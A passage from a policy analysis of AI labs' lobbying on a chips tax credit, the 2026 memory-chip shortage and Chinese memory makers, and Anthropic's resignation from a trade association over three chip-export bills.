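The credit would be worth more than the data-centre exemption. A 35 per cent credit on the $50 billion site above would be $17.5 billion, more than twice the duty. Lehane put planned investment in Stargate at over $400 billion in three years, and 35 per cent of $400 billion is $140 billion. Both figures are upper limits because they assume all spending would qualify, and Lehane did not specify which costs would. Partners such as Oracle would receive some of the credit as owners of the buildings, and OpenAI would benefit from that share only if they charged it less.

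Lehane had several other requests for the supply chain. The government should offer manufacturers grants, loans and loan guarantees, and stockpile copper, aluminium, rare earths and raw materials for chips. It should also aim for 100 gigawatts of new power capacity a year. America had added 51 gigawatts in 2024, he wrote, while China added 429. (He also wanted looser export rules for safety testing.)

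### The dispute over loan guarantees

Nine days after the letter, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the government might provide a "backstop" for the financing of AI infrastructure. Under a loan guarantee, the government repays the lender if the borrower cannot. If a guarantee cut the interest on a $10 billion loan from 9 to 5 per cent, the borrower would save $400 million a year, but taxpayers could lose up to $10 billion.

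Friar withdrew the remark within hours, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. The next day Sacks, the White House's lead official on AI, ruled out a federal bailout for the industry. Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that it had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories in the United States. BingX's *OpenAI Seeks Expansion of Chips Act Tax Credit* also reports that the company denied wanting a bailout.

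On 7 November Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) drew attention to the October letter, which made the correction look incomplete. Altman's statement about data centres was consistent with the letter, because Lehane had asked for guarantees for manufacturers but a tax credit for data centres. Altman's claim about chip factories is harder to reconcile with the letter, because Lehane had also proposed financial support, including loan guarantees, for producers of grid equipment and industrial materials. Altman may have meant only talks about particular loans.

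Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, objected to the tax credit as well. On 18 November she wrote to Sacks and Kratsios that OpenAI wanted to repurpose it "to subsidize its AI data center buildout". That fairly describes the request for data centres. Altman had disowned loan guarantees, which cost taxpayers little if the borrower succeeds, but OpenAI was still asking for a credit that would cost them money on every qualifying project, even if the company did well.

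### Cheaper inputs or a faster race

OpenAI's request can be read as ordinary business lobbying. Carmakers and chipmakers ask for tax credits too, and a company that has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars would want one regardless of its views on AI risk. Much of what Lehane proposed, such as more transformers and power lines, would also help businesses outside AI.

On a less charitable reading, OpenAI was asking the public to pay for speeding up a race it considers dangerous. The letter does not mention the Charter's concern about racing. Lehane did ask for more staff and resources for the government's AI testing centre, but none of the subsidies depended on safety measures. He also proposed shielding companies that voluntarily work with the centre from state laws on frontier safety.

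OpenAI could answer that America needs a larger lead over China in order to be careful. A subsidy is a poor way to get that kind of lead. Suppose American labs would reach some dangerous capability in 24 months and Chinese labs in 33. If a subsidy brings the American date forward to 20 months, the lead grows from 9 months to 13, but everyone has four months less to prepare for the first such system. An export control that delays China to 37 months gives the same lead without losing that time. (These figures are invented.)

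The tax credit might not speed up the AI race much, though. If the supply of chips or memory is fixed for a year or two, a credit for every buyer would mostly let sellers raise prices. Help for electrical transformer factories would add more capacity, so it may speed up the race more than anything else in the letter, even though it is the least controversial part.

Lehane's language is weak evidence for either reading. He was writing to an administration that wanted to beat China, and a company that cared only about costs would have talked about speed and China too. Anthropic also wanted to build fast, and had asked the same office in March 2025 for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027.

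OpenAI's response to a less favourable tax credit would reveal more about its motives. Congress could limit the credit to companies that admit outside evaluators and accept common limits on training runs, or pay a higher rate for data centres that open two years later. A company mainly interested in cheaper inputs would accept if the savings exceeded the cost of the conditions, while one determined to stay ahead would turn down even a generous offer if it meant falling behind. Internal plans could also help if they showed whether OpenAI meant to use the extra computing power to serve customers, do safety research or train larger models sooner.

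Lehane requested the credit almost a year before Altman agreed that AI development needed to slow down. OpenAI still supported tax incentives in its June 2026 agenda, but too vaguely to show whether it meant this credit. If OpenAI has lobbied for the same credit without conditions since September, that would be stronger evidence against its commitment to slowing down than the original letter.

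## Memory chips: the 2026 shortage and the question of Chinese suppliers

OpenAI wanted a tax credit to make data centres cheaper, but in 2026 memory chips were so scarce that money alone could not secure enough to fill them. Officials in Washington had to consider whether memory firms should reserve some chips for carmakers and makers of medical devices, and whether American companies should buy from Chinese suppliers with alleged military ties. Both decisions affect how much hardware the labs can get, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a public position on record on either.

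### How AI demand caused the shortage

The Wire China reports that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron control around 90 per cent of the DRAM market. It also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used 92 per cent of the world's HBM in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on that list because they mostly get their memory inside accelerators that other companies design. Demand for HBM grew by 150 per cent in 2023 and by more than 200 per cent in 2024, reaching at least 7.5 times its 2022 level.

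Memory firms cannot build factories nearly that fast. The market researcher IDC projected that DRAM supply would grow by 16 per cent in 2026. The firms therefore moved existing production to HBM and made less of the ordinary DRAM that goes into phones, laptops and cars.

A small shift of this kind can raise prices a great deal, because a phone maker cannot ship a phone without memory. Suppose the firms start with 100,000 wafers a month and raise HBM's share from 10 to 25 per cent. Ordinary DRAM falls from 90,000 wafers to 75,000, or by 17 per cent. If a 1 per cent rise in price makes buyers cut their purchases by only 0.13 per cent, the price has to rise by a factor of

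(75 ÷ 90)^(−1/0.13) ≈ 4

before demand falls to match supply. These numbers are invented. In the real market AI servers also wanted more ordinary DRAM, which pushed prices up further.

DRAM prices roughly quadrupled between the autumn of 2025 and the summer of 2026, according to *The True Cost of Cheap Chips* (Akhter, 2026). The Wire China, citing Counterpoint Research, reports a more than sevenfold rise in the year to February. The two estimates probably track different products, since prices for small lots bought at short notice swing far more than prices under long contracts.

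The shortage has also affected industries outside AI. *Chipmakers urge White House to avoid broad memory market interventions* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Apple raised the prices of several devices in June and that S&P Global had predicted DRAM for vehicles might double in price by the end of 2027. AI companies are affected too. TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung* reports that Samsung has sold all the HBM it will make in 2027, and that SK Hynix's output is effectively committed through 2029. SK Hynix's head of HBM sales told analysts that customers wanted more than twice what the company could supply. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about the shortage, lists memory among the pressures on both labs' finances.

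### OpenAI's 900,000 wafers

Of the two labs, only OpenAI has a large public agreement on memory chips. On 1 October 2025 it announced partnerships with Samsung and SK Hynix under which the two firms would expand production, "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month" (OpenAI, 2025). A wafer start is a blank wafer entering the production line.

The wording leaves it unclear whether OpenAI would buy 900,000 wafers a month or the suppliers would make that many. Most observers took the figure as OpenAI's own demand. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade newspaper, described a long-term supply of up to that amount and reported that both chipmakers had confirmed the figure. Kim Yong-beom, a South Korean presidential adviser, described it as an order OpenAI was "seeking", according to Contrary Research.

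TrendForce's *OpenAI’s Stargate 900k DRAM Wafers Could Hit 40% of Global Output* relays the estimate that made the agreements famous. If 900,000 wafers are 40 per cent of world output, the world was making

900,000 ÷ 0.40 = 2.25 million wafers a month.

OpenAI's share would shrink as the industry grew. Deutscher reports that SEMI, a trade association for chipmakers and their suppliers, expects memory capacity to grow by 19 per cent a year. At that rate the world would make about 4.5 million wafers a month four years later, and OpenAI's 900,000 would be 20 per cent of the total.

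Even so, it is hard to see how OpenAI would use 900,000 wafers of memory a month. If one wafer yields 300 good layers of HBM with 3 gigabytes each, its 900 gigabytes would be enough for about three of Nvidia's B300 accelerators. A year's supply would then equip about 34 million accelerators. At 2 kilowatts each, they would need nearly 70 gigawatts of power, more than all the capacity America added in 2024. The number of accelerators would be lower in practice, because OpenAI would turn some of the wafers into ordinary DRAM for servers and future accelerators will carry more memory. But 900,000 wafers a month still looks more like the most OpenAI might want than the amount it plans to buy.

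The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM With No Obligation to Buy* describes the agreements as letters of intent that oblige nobody to deliver or accept any chips. OpenAI, Samsung and SK Hynix have not published how many wafers have changed hands since. A low number would not prove that OpenAI was short of memory, because Nvidia and AMD buy the memory for most of the accelerators it uses.

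The Deep Dive argues that the letters caused much of the shortage anyway, because suppliers and rival buyers treated them as firm demand. Contract prices surged after the announcement, and in December 2025 Micron closed Crucial, its consumer memory brand, to concentrate on data centres. In March 2026 OpenAI and Oracle dropped a plan to enlarge their Texas campus from 1.2 to 2 gigawatts, which The Deep Dive took as a sign that the demand was unravelling. The argument is somewhat plausible for late 2025, when frightened buyers might well have placed extra orders. It is much less convincing now, because memory firms would not have sold out their production for 2027 and beyond if the shortage had depended on one customer's unsigned orders.

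OpenAI was still looking for memory a year later. Altman took OpenAI's vice-president of hardware to Seoul around the start of November 2026. He met about 50 Samsung executives, including the head of the company's chip division, and had lunch with the chairman of SK Group. TechRadar reports that none of the companies announced a new supply deal.

### Proposals to share out the supply

On 3 June 2026 nine trade groups from other industries told the treasury and commerce secretaries in a letter that AI data centres "consume an enormous share of available memory chip capacity", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trade groups warn US gov't of strain in chip supply*. The groups included the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the National Retail Federation and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association. They wanted the government to support more chipmaking in America and to ensure that memory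 firms served every part of the market. Uko (2026), in *Industry coalition urges Trump administration to take urgent action*, also lists telecommunications among the industries at risk.

The groups had a stronger case about supply than about price. Memory makes up little of a car's value, so a carmaker would pay four times the normal price before it stopped a production line. But many cars use older types of DRAM that memory firms have been retiring in favour of newer, more profitable ones, and a carmaker cannot switch types without redesigning and retesting its electronics. A carmaker that depends on the older types may therefore get no chips for a year or more, even if it offers to pay more.

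Some advocates of intervention want the president to use the allocation powers in the Defense Production Act. In principle, officials could reserve a tenth of a firm's DRAM for cars and medical devices, and the firm would have to make its AI customers wait.

This is difficult because most DRAM is made outside the United States. Samsung and SK Hynix make theirs in South Korea, apart from an SK Hynix plant in China. Micron makes most of its DRAM in Taiwan and Japan, and its new factory in Idaho is not due to produce wafers until 2027. An American order could bind Micron, but the government would need diplomacy or the threat of tariffs to influence the two Korean firms, which had about 64 per cent of DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026. An order that bound only Micron might also lead its AI customers to offer the Korean firms even higher prices.

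Another idea is to attach conditions to money from the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chip production in the United States. All three memory firms won awards under it, and the Trump administration has reopened an award before, as when it converted Intel's into a stake of about 10 per cent in the company in August 2025. But Samsung's award supports processor factories and SK Hynix's supports an HBM packaging plant, so the government would be using grants for other products to influence how these firms divide the DRAM they make in Korea.

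SEMI objected to interventions of this kind in a letter to the secretaries of the treasury, defence, commerce and state, which Bloomberg reported on 2 July. It asked them to avoid "interventions that distort pricing or capacity decisions". SEMI warned that intervention would make the shortage worse (Constantin, 2026, *Chip industry warns US against memory market meddling*). It preferred long-term purchase contracts and tax relief to lower the price of consumer electronics.

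The association has an obvious interest, since its members include Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which have profited greatly from high prices. Its argument about investment is still sound. Memory firms already build cautiously because they fear a glut, and they would have even less reason to build factories if they expected the government to redirect their best customers' orders whenever prices rose. Its proposed remedies are less convincing. Tax relief helps people afford expensive laptops but doesn't increase the supply of chips, and it may even raise prices. Long-term contracts favour buyers who can commit billions of dollars years ahead, which few companies outside AI can do.

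### Apple and the Chinese memory makers

China has two large memory firms. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) makes DRAM and has about 5 per cent of the world market. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) has about 11 per cent of the market for NAND flash, the storage that keeps data when the power is off. The Wire China reports that 97 per cent of CXMT's revenue in 2025 came from mainland China and Hong Kong, and that its sales in the first quarter of 2026 were more than eight times those a year earlier.

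In June 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing six people familiar with the talks, that Apple had been lobbying the Commerce Department and other officials about buying from CXMT (relayed in Constantin 2026, *Apple wants US approval to buy chips from CXMT*). Apple wanted assurances that the government would not later put CXMT on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Akhter reports that Apple promised to use the chips only in devices it sells in China, and that Dell and HP were also evaluating CXMT's memory.

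Apple had good reason to ask first. In September 2022 four senators, including Marco Rubio, wrote to express "extreme concern" that Apple might buy memory from YMTC. Less than three months later the Biden administration put YMTC on the Entity List. Rubio is now secretary of state and was one of the officials SEMI wrote to.

Micron stands to lose most from such purchases and has reportedly pressed Washington for tighter limits on its Chinese rivals. In a recent quarterly filing, it warned investors of "increasing competition" from state-backed firms and named CXMT and YMTC. Like Yandle's bootleggers, Micron would profit from a rule that others support on principle, by keeping its customers and prices.

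### What each list forbids

American law has several blacklists, though participants in this dispute often talk about "the blacklist" as if there were only one. None of those now in force stops a private company from buying CXMT's chips for its own use.

The Pentagon's 1260H list, named after a section of the defence bill for 2021, identifies companies that it considers Chinese military companies operating in the United States. Since the end of June 2026 the Pentagon may not sign contracts with them directly. From the end of June 2027 it also may not buy their products through other companies, except as components in another company's product. CXMT joined the list in January 2025 and stayed on it after a review in June 2026, according to Evertiq's *CXMT sues Pentagon over ‘Chinese military company’ designation* (2026).

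Congress dealt with components in a separate law, Section 5949 of the defence bill for 2023. From 23 December 2027, it limits federal purchases of electronics that contain chips from CXMT, YMTC or SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. In early 2026, the council that writes federal purchasing rules proposed the details. Zuhair reports in *The U.S. Moves Once Again to Ban Chinese Memory* that the proposal covers off-the-shelf products and purchases of $15,000 or less.

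This rule could affect AI companies even though they sell no hardware to the government. The council's definition covers services that use a chip from any of the three firms. Read literally, it could include an AI model that a federal agency uses over the internet, if the servers running it contain CXMT memory. A cloud company with federal customers would then have to keep Chinese memory out of some data centres, or track which servers contain it.

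The Commerce Department's Entity List works in the other direction, requiring a licence to send American goods, software or technology to a listed company. Constantin describes it as restricting American buyers, but it does not forbid them to buy from companies on the list. In practice, a listing could still make buying harder. Before Apple uses a new memory chip, its engineers exchange specifications and test results with the supplier, and sending some of that information to a listed company would require a licence. Returning a faulty chip for analysis could require one too. A listing would also make it harder for CXMT to get American machines and spare parts, on top of the equipment controls it already faces.

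| Control | What it restricts | Position in early December 2026 | Could Apple still buy CXMT memory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1260H list | Pentagon contracts with the company | CXMT and YMTC listed | Yes |
| Section 5949 | Federal purchases of products with the company's chips | Starts in December 2027 | Yes, but not for products that agencies buy under the rule |
| Entity List | Exports of American goods and technology to the company | YMTC listed; lawmakers want CXMT added | Yes, though working with the supplier might need licences |
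| Ban from the American market | Sales of the company's chips in the United States | Proposal only | Only for products it sells elsewhere |

On 14 July 2026 a bipartisan group of lawmakers asked the Commerce Department to put CXMT on the Entity List. Moolenaar, who had argued in January that the DRAM shortage should limit sales of H200s to China, was also behind this letter. In November Senator Tom Cotton went further and called for banning CXMT from the American market (Seyfferth, 2026, *Senator Cotton fordert US-Verbot für Chinas Speicherhersteller CXMT*). The department did not include CXMT when it added seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List on 23 November over fears that they were diverting advanced chips (日本時事新聞, 2026, *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに*).

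CXMT sued the Pentagon in a federal court in Washington on 28 August to get off the department's list, arguing that its chips follow ordinary civilian industry standards, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's top DRAM maker CXMT sues Pentagon over its blacklisting*. A lawyer quoted in the South China Morning Post's *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026) expects the case to test whether broad ties to China's industry ministry or its state-asset regulator are enough to make a company military-linked. He also thinks recent rulings show that judges will examine the government's evidence. A victory would not protect CXMT from the Entity List, which the Commerce Department manages under different rules.

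### Would Chinese memory help American buyers?

Buying from CXMT would relieve the shortage only if CXMT made more memory as a result. If Apple bought chips that CXMT would otherwise have sold to a Chinese phone maker, that phone maker would have to find the same quantity elsewhere, probably from Samsung or SK Hynix, and the global shortage would be unchanged. If CXMT instead expanded output by a fifth to serve Apple, world supply would rise by about 1 per cent. Assuming, as earlier, that demand responds only weakly to price, prices would fall by about 7 per cent.

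An AI lab could gain from that even without buying Chinese chips, because any Korean chips Apple doesn't need leave some capacity for other customers. The gain would probably be small in the near term, because CXMT has Chinese buyers for nearly everything it makes. The Wire China's analysts see the same shortage in China as in America.

The case against buying is mostly about the longer term. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told The Wire China that dependence on cheap Chinese memory "ends up eroding our industrial base". Akhter argues that Apple's approval would help CXMT, a state-backed firm, become a global competitor even if every chip stayed in China, because it would show other customers that CXMT's memory meets Apple's standards. He is a data-centre lawyer at Microsoft, writing in his own name, and he discloses that Microsoft benefits from cheap, plentiful memory. His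 argument is more credible than the same argument from Micron because he wants CXMT on the Entity List even though that would keep a low-cost supplier away from Western buyers in the near term.

CXMT has also been developing high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Huawei needs for its AI accelerators as much as Nvidia does. A lab that wants to keep computing power from China therefore has a reason to support tighter limits on CXMT. Wanting cheap memory is a weaker reason to oppose them.

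### The labs' silence

No public record shows OpenAI or Anthropic taking a side on allocation or on Chinese memory. The published accounts of the June and July letters mention neither lab, and reports on CXMT name Apple, Dell and HP as the interested American buyers. No trade association appears to have taken up either issue on the labs' behalf.

The lobbying reports compared earlier support this only in part. Anthropic's report has no entry on memory, but it covers only the quarter in which the nine trade groups wrote their letter, not July, when SEMI's letter and the congressional letter followed. OpenAI's reports are too general to be evidence either way.

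The filings also do not cover contact with foreign governments. OpenAI announced its memory partnerships after Altman and the heads of Samsung and SK met South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, at the presidential office in Seoul. On the same day, it signed an agreement with the Korean science ministry to explore building data centres. This is the closest either lab has come to seeking a government's help in getting memory, and American law did not require OpenAI to report it as lobbying. OpenAI has since expanded its commercial ties with Samsung, and said in September 2026 that the two were working on next-generation chips, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says working with Samsung on next-generation chips, deepening cooperation* (2026).

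On a podcast in late October, Altman called it "quite terrible" that so much of the world's DRAM sits in personal computers. His reason, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO says it's 'quite terrible' for your PC to have RAM*, was that data centres use it more fully. *Sam Altman is upset at you for hoarding RAM* (Moon, 2026) reports his complaint that people barely use the memory they have. He has a point, because a server can share its memory among many users around the clock, while a laptop spends most of the day shut. But laptop owners also pay for memory so that they can work offline and keep private files at home. After a public backlash, Altman said he wanted the world to have "tons of memory", according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman backpedals*.

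He expressed an opinion about memory allocation but did not ask any government to act on it. He didn't need to, because without a government order, memory goes to whoever offers the most money or the longest contract, usually AI companies and their suppliers. A lab that likes this arrangement gains nothing by campaigning for it unless someone is close to changing it, and the trade groups' request was still far from becoming a draft order.

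SEMI was also already arguing against intervention, on behalf of memory firms that earn more from AI customers than from carmakers. The labs could benefit from this without paying for it or signing anything. Joining in would have required them to explain publicly why chatbots should get memory chips before heart monitors do. The reaction to Altman's podcast suggests that this argument would have drawn criticism.

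For these reasons, the silence is weak evidence of either lab's motives. If 95 per cent of self-interested labs and 90 per cent of principled ones would have kept quiet, silence lowers the probability that a lab acts on principle from 50 to 49 per cent. Anthropic's silence on CXMT is slightly more surprising, because it has often argued for keeping AI hardware from China. But Amodei has called for denying chipmaking equipment to adversaries, which would restrict CXMT's growth more than a dispute over Apple's phones, so Anthropic may have seen no need for a separate campaign.

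Both labs' leaders agreed in September 2026 that AI development should slow down. Memory allocation would have slowed it, but crudely. An order that sent DRAM to carmakers would have taken memory from safety research and ordinary customers as well as from large training runs, while Chinese labs kept whatever CXMT could make. Someone who accepts Amodei's argument that America must keep its lead could therefore oppose allocation in good conscience, but a lab that simply wanted more memory would oppose it too.

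## Anthropic's break with its trade association over three chip bills

Neither lab has publicly taken a side on memory, but Anthropic publicly backs three bills that would limit China's access to chips and chipmaking tools. In September 2026 it resigned from the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association whose members include Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, because ITI wanted Congress to drop the bills from the yearly defence bill, the NDAA. ITI confirmed the resignation and the reason for it. It is harder to tell how much Anthropic gave up by backing the bills.

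### What the bills would do

The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review individual chip sales. Its lead sponsor is Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the bill, explains that the bill would treat exports of chips capable of training or running frontier models as foreign military sales, which Congress can already review. The Commerce Department would have to notify Congress and wait for a review period to end before licensing sales of such chips to an adversary, according to Curi (2026), in *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips*. As American Compass summarises the bill, sales of chips below the very top tier must also not benefit an adversary's military or harm America's supply. Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* adds that companies could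 still sell weaker chips, such as Nvidia's H20, to most Chinese buyers without a licence.

The effect of the AI OVERWATCH Act depends largely on whether a chip sale would go ahead if Congress did nothing. An arms sale goes ahead unless both chambers vote to block it, and the president can veto their resolution. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, and Congress has never blocked an arms sale that way. If the Act worked the same way, it would mostly add delay and publicity. But Tom's Hardware describes the bill as requiring Congress to approve sales of the better chips, so inaction would stop a sale.

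Curi says the review period is 18 months, cut from two years, whereas Congress usually gets 30 days or less to review an arms sale. Nvidia releases a new generation of accelerators about once a year, so chips held for 18 months would be outdated by the time they shipped, and the review would work much like a ban.

Two Republicans, Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, sponsor the Senate and House versions of the Chip Security Act, which deals with smuggling. The bill would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location, and exporters to tell the government if they learn that a chip has been diverted or tampered with, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Huizenga's amendment, filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, would require officials to consult outside experts on these mechanisms and report to Congress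 within 210 days.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip's distance from the server is at most

distance ≤ (speed of light × round-trip time) ÷ 2.

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip cannot be in China. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be busy. The method also can't detect a Chinese company that rents the chip over the internet, since the chip stays where it should be. FDD Action's coalition asked Congress for a separate measure against remote access.

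The MATCH Act covers the machines that make chips. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, introduced it with Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and Senators Jim Risch and Andy Kim. It would direct the Commerce and State departments to persuade allied countries to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to adversaries' factories. If an ally did not restrict those sales, the United States would apply its own controls to that country's firms, Roll Call reports. American law can reach foreign machines that contain American parts or technology. ASML, for example, gets the light sources for its lithography machines from a subsidiary in San Diego.

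Under a committee text that the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) published in April, officials would by default deny licences for equipment bound for key chip factories in the countries concerned, and companies would need a licence even to service machines already there. These machines need regular spare parts and visits from the maker's engineers, so a Chinese factory that had stockpiled them could still lose output if nobody was allowed to repair them.

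| Bill | Main sponsors | What it controls | House Foreign Affairs Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Mast | Sales of advanced chips to adversaries | Approved 42–2 in January 2026 |
| Chip Security Act | Huizenga, Cotton | The location of exported chips | Approved 42–0 in March 2026 |
| MATCH Act | Ricketts, Schumer, Risch, Kim | Chipmaking equipment and its servicing | Approved after an April 2026 draft |

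### From the committee to the defence bill

*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report republished by Senator Banks's office, said in July that all three chip bills would go into the manager's amendment to the Senate's defence bill, a package of changes that the bill's leaders agree on in advance so that senators can adopt them together. In *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, Rocco called the decision major progress on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had also campaigned for the GAIN AI Act.

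The GAIN AI Act is a reason for caution because it also got into the Senate's package but failed after the White House lobbied against it.

The White House's position on the new bills is mixed. Curi reports that it gave technical assistance on them before they went into the package, which usually means that officials commented on the drafting and does not imply that they approved. By August the White House opposed the bills, according to Semafor. The White House's lead official on AI had already criticised the AI OVERWATCH Act, according to a Lawfare analysis.

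The bills also have conservative support. In August, American Compass, Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation asked the House's Republican leaders to keep them in the final defence bill. The foundation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime*, the text of the groups' letter, argues that advanced computing is critical to American intelligence, cyber-warfare and weapons, and that it offers economic advantages the country "should not trade away".

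By late September the defence bill was stuck until after the November elections. A scandal over Nvidia chips that had reached China then sharply increased political support for the chip bills. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reported on 24 November that many Republicans expected a bill with tighter controls, possibly with enough votes to override a veto. On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee about smuggling and about sales to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, told him that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

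Nvidia had tried to head off criticism at the hearing. Three days earlier, it announced larger export-control and national security programmes, as Dille (2026) reported in *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*. Huang planned to tell senators that Nvidia had not knowingly sold advanced chips to companies that diverted them to China, according to CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). In early December the three bills were far more likely to pass than they had been in the summer, but none had become law.

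### ITI's letter and Anthropic's resignation

Mike Flynn, one of ITI's senior lobbyists, told the Senate in June that the association represents 80 companies (*Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*, 2026). On 3 September 2026, ITI and other industry groups wrote to the armed services committees of both chambers, asking them to remove the three bills from the defence bill. Anthropic then told ITI that it was leaving, which Curi first reported on 8 September.

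ITI's main argument was about trust in American technology. The groups wrote that even "the impression of deepening U.S. government control" over it was harmful, and that the Chip Security Act would reinforce a perception that American products are unsafe to rely on. A foreign bank or ministry might reasonably wonder whether the U.S. government could one day switch off a chip that it requires to report its location. China used this fear in July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, after American lawmakers had proposed tracking chips.

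That episode supports ITI less than it seems to, because the bills' supporters want to lose China as a customer. The argument is stronger for buyers in India or the Gulf, who can choose other suppliers over the long run. Its strength also depends on the chip's design. A chip that only responds to timing checks gives Washington much less power than one with a remote off switch, though a nervous buyer might suspect that an off switch would be added later.

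ITI also argued that the bills would weaken America's dominance of world markets, and it called the 18-month review "an eternity". Huang has similarly argued for years that a ban would hand the Chinese market to Chinese chipmakers, according to Talking Points Memo. But Beijing has held back imports of the H200 to protect domestic suppliers, so Nvidia may lose much of that market whatever Congress does, which makes the argument less persuasive.

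The groups objected that the MATCH Act would damage diplomacy with the allies whose help it requires. The Dutch government has also objected, because the bill would affect ASML's sales of deep-ultraviolet machines, an older type than the extreme-ultraviolet machines China already cannot buy. Chinese factories can make fairly advanced chips with the older machines by exposing each layer several times. The Dutch would lose revenue, and might cooperate less on other controls if they resent American pressure. Supporters answer that years of polite negotiation gave China time to stockpile.

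Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that the Chinese government denounced the bills after they entered the Senate package. Beijing's complaint resembles ITI's, but the target of a trade restriction can be expected to object to it, so the complaint is weak evidence about whether the bills would harm American companies.

ITI had opposed similar measures before. In a letter dated 8 September 2025, a year before the news of Anthropic's exit, ITI (2025) called the GAIN AI Act "overly broad" and warned that it would strain the export bureau's limited resources. Anthropic reportedly supported the Act. If Anthropic was already an ITI member, it stayed despite that disagreement but left over the one in 2026, perhaps because ITI was now fighting three bills at once and all three had a good chance of passing.

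### OpenAI, Google and the members that stayed

An ITI spokesperson told Curi that Anthropic had left because of the membership's "broad consensus position" and added, "Our membership is aligned that these bills undermine the American tech stack."

This doesn't show what OpenAI, Google or any other member thinks. Anthropic, which supported all three bills, was still a member when ITI sent its letter, so ITI evidently didn't need every member's agreement to send one. Nvidia and AMD, both ITI members, would have to change their products under the Chip Security Act and could lose sales under the AI OVERWATCH Act. Most of the other members sell software or services and may hardly have considered the bills.

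The letter is weak evidence that OpenAI opposed the bills. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ITI would have sent it 95 per cent of the time if OpenAI opposed the bills and 80 per cent of the time if OpenAI quietly supported them. The letter would then raise the probability that OpenAI opposed them from 50 per cent to only 54 per cent.

The members' conduct after 8 September is somewhat more informative. Once Anthropic had left and ITI had claimed that everyone else agreed, OpenAI and Google could easily have disputed the claim, and neither appears to have done so. But companies belong to ITI for its work on tariffs, tax, privacy and much else, so a member that disagreed about chips might well stay and see no reason to quarrel publicly with Nvidia.

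Google has a clearer interest than OpenAI because it designs accelerators, and export rules can apply to its chips as well as Nvidia's. OpenAI mainly buys and rents chips, and its position on chip sales to China has changed over time. Membership of ITI is much weaker evidence of either company's position than a signed letter, which would have committed it to particular arguments.

There is direct evidence that Anthropic supports all three bills. Its lobbying report and Amodei's June essay had already shown support for two of them, and its resignation from the trade association removed any doubt about the third, the Chip Security Act.

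### Anthropic's case for the controls

Anthropic explained its reasoning most fully in Senate testimony on 2 December 2025, before the House committee voted on any of the bills. Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, testified before a subcommittee chaired by Ricketts, who later introduced the MATCH Act.

He argued that building frontier AI takes energy, talent and compute, and that China lags meaningfully only in compute. China's electricity grid has far more spare capacity than America's, and its universities produce more scientists and engineers. That makes chips and the tools to make them "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up, since Washington can block chip sales to China but can't reduce its power supply or its number of graduates.

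Chhabra estimated that the best American-designed accelerators were about four times as capable as China's best, and that companies made perhaps a hundred times as many of them. Together, these figures imply an advantage of about 400 to 1 in new computing power. The analysis Anthropic cited later puts Huawei at 4 per cent of Nvidia's capacity in 2026, or an advantage of 25 to 1. The two estimates cover different years and companies, and Huawei has been expanding, but the sixteenfold difference shows how uncertain the size of the lead is. By either estimate, American chips could add a great deal to China's supply.

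He thought equipment gave more lasting leverage than chips. A country can smuggle or stockpile chips, but they wear out and go out of date, whereas a full set of chipmaking tools can keep producing new ones for years. He wanted allied controls to match American ones and cover parts and servicing, which is essentially what the MATCH Act does. He also pointed out that when only American toolmakers stop selling, foreign competitors take their customers and China gets the machines anyway. This is a good argument for acting together with allies, but it doesn't show that threatening them is the best way to get their cooperation.

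Two of his other examples do less to support chip controls. He compared relaxing them to the decision to let China into the World Trade Organization, which many people in Washington now regret, but regret over a trade deal is not evidence of what shipping H200s would do. He also described a spying campaign in September 2025 in which, according to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, with the AI carrying out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The campaign is good evidence that AI already matters for national security, but none of the three bills would have stopped it, because the attackers used an American model over the internet.

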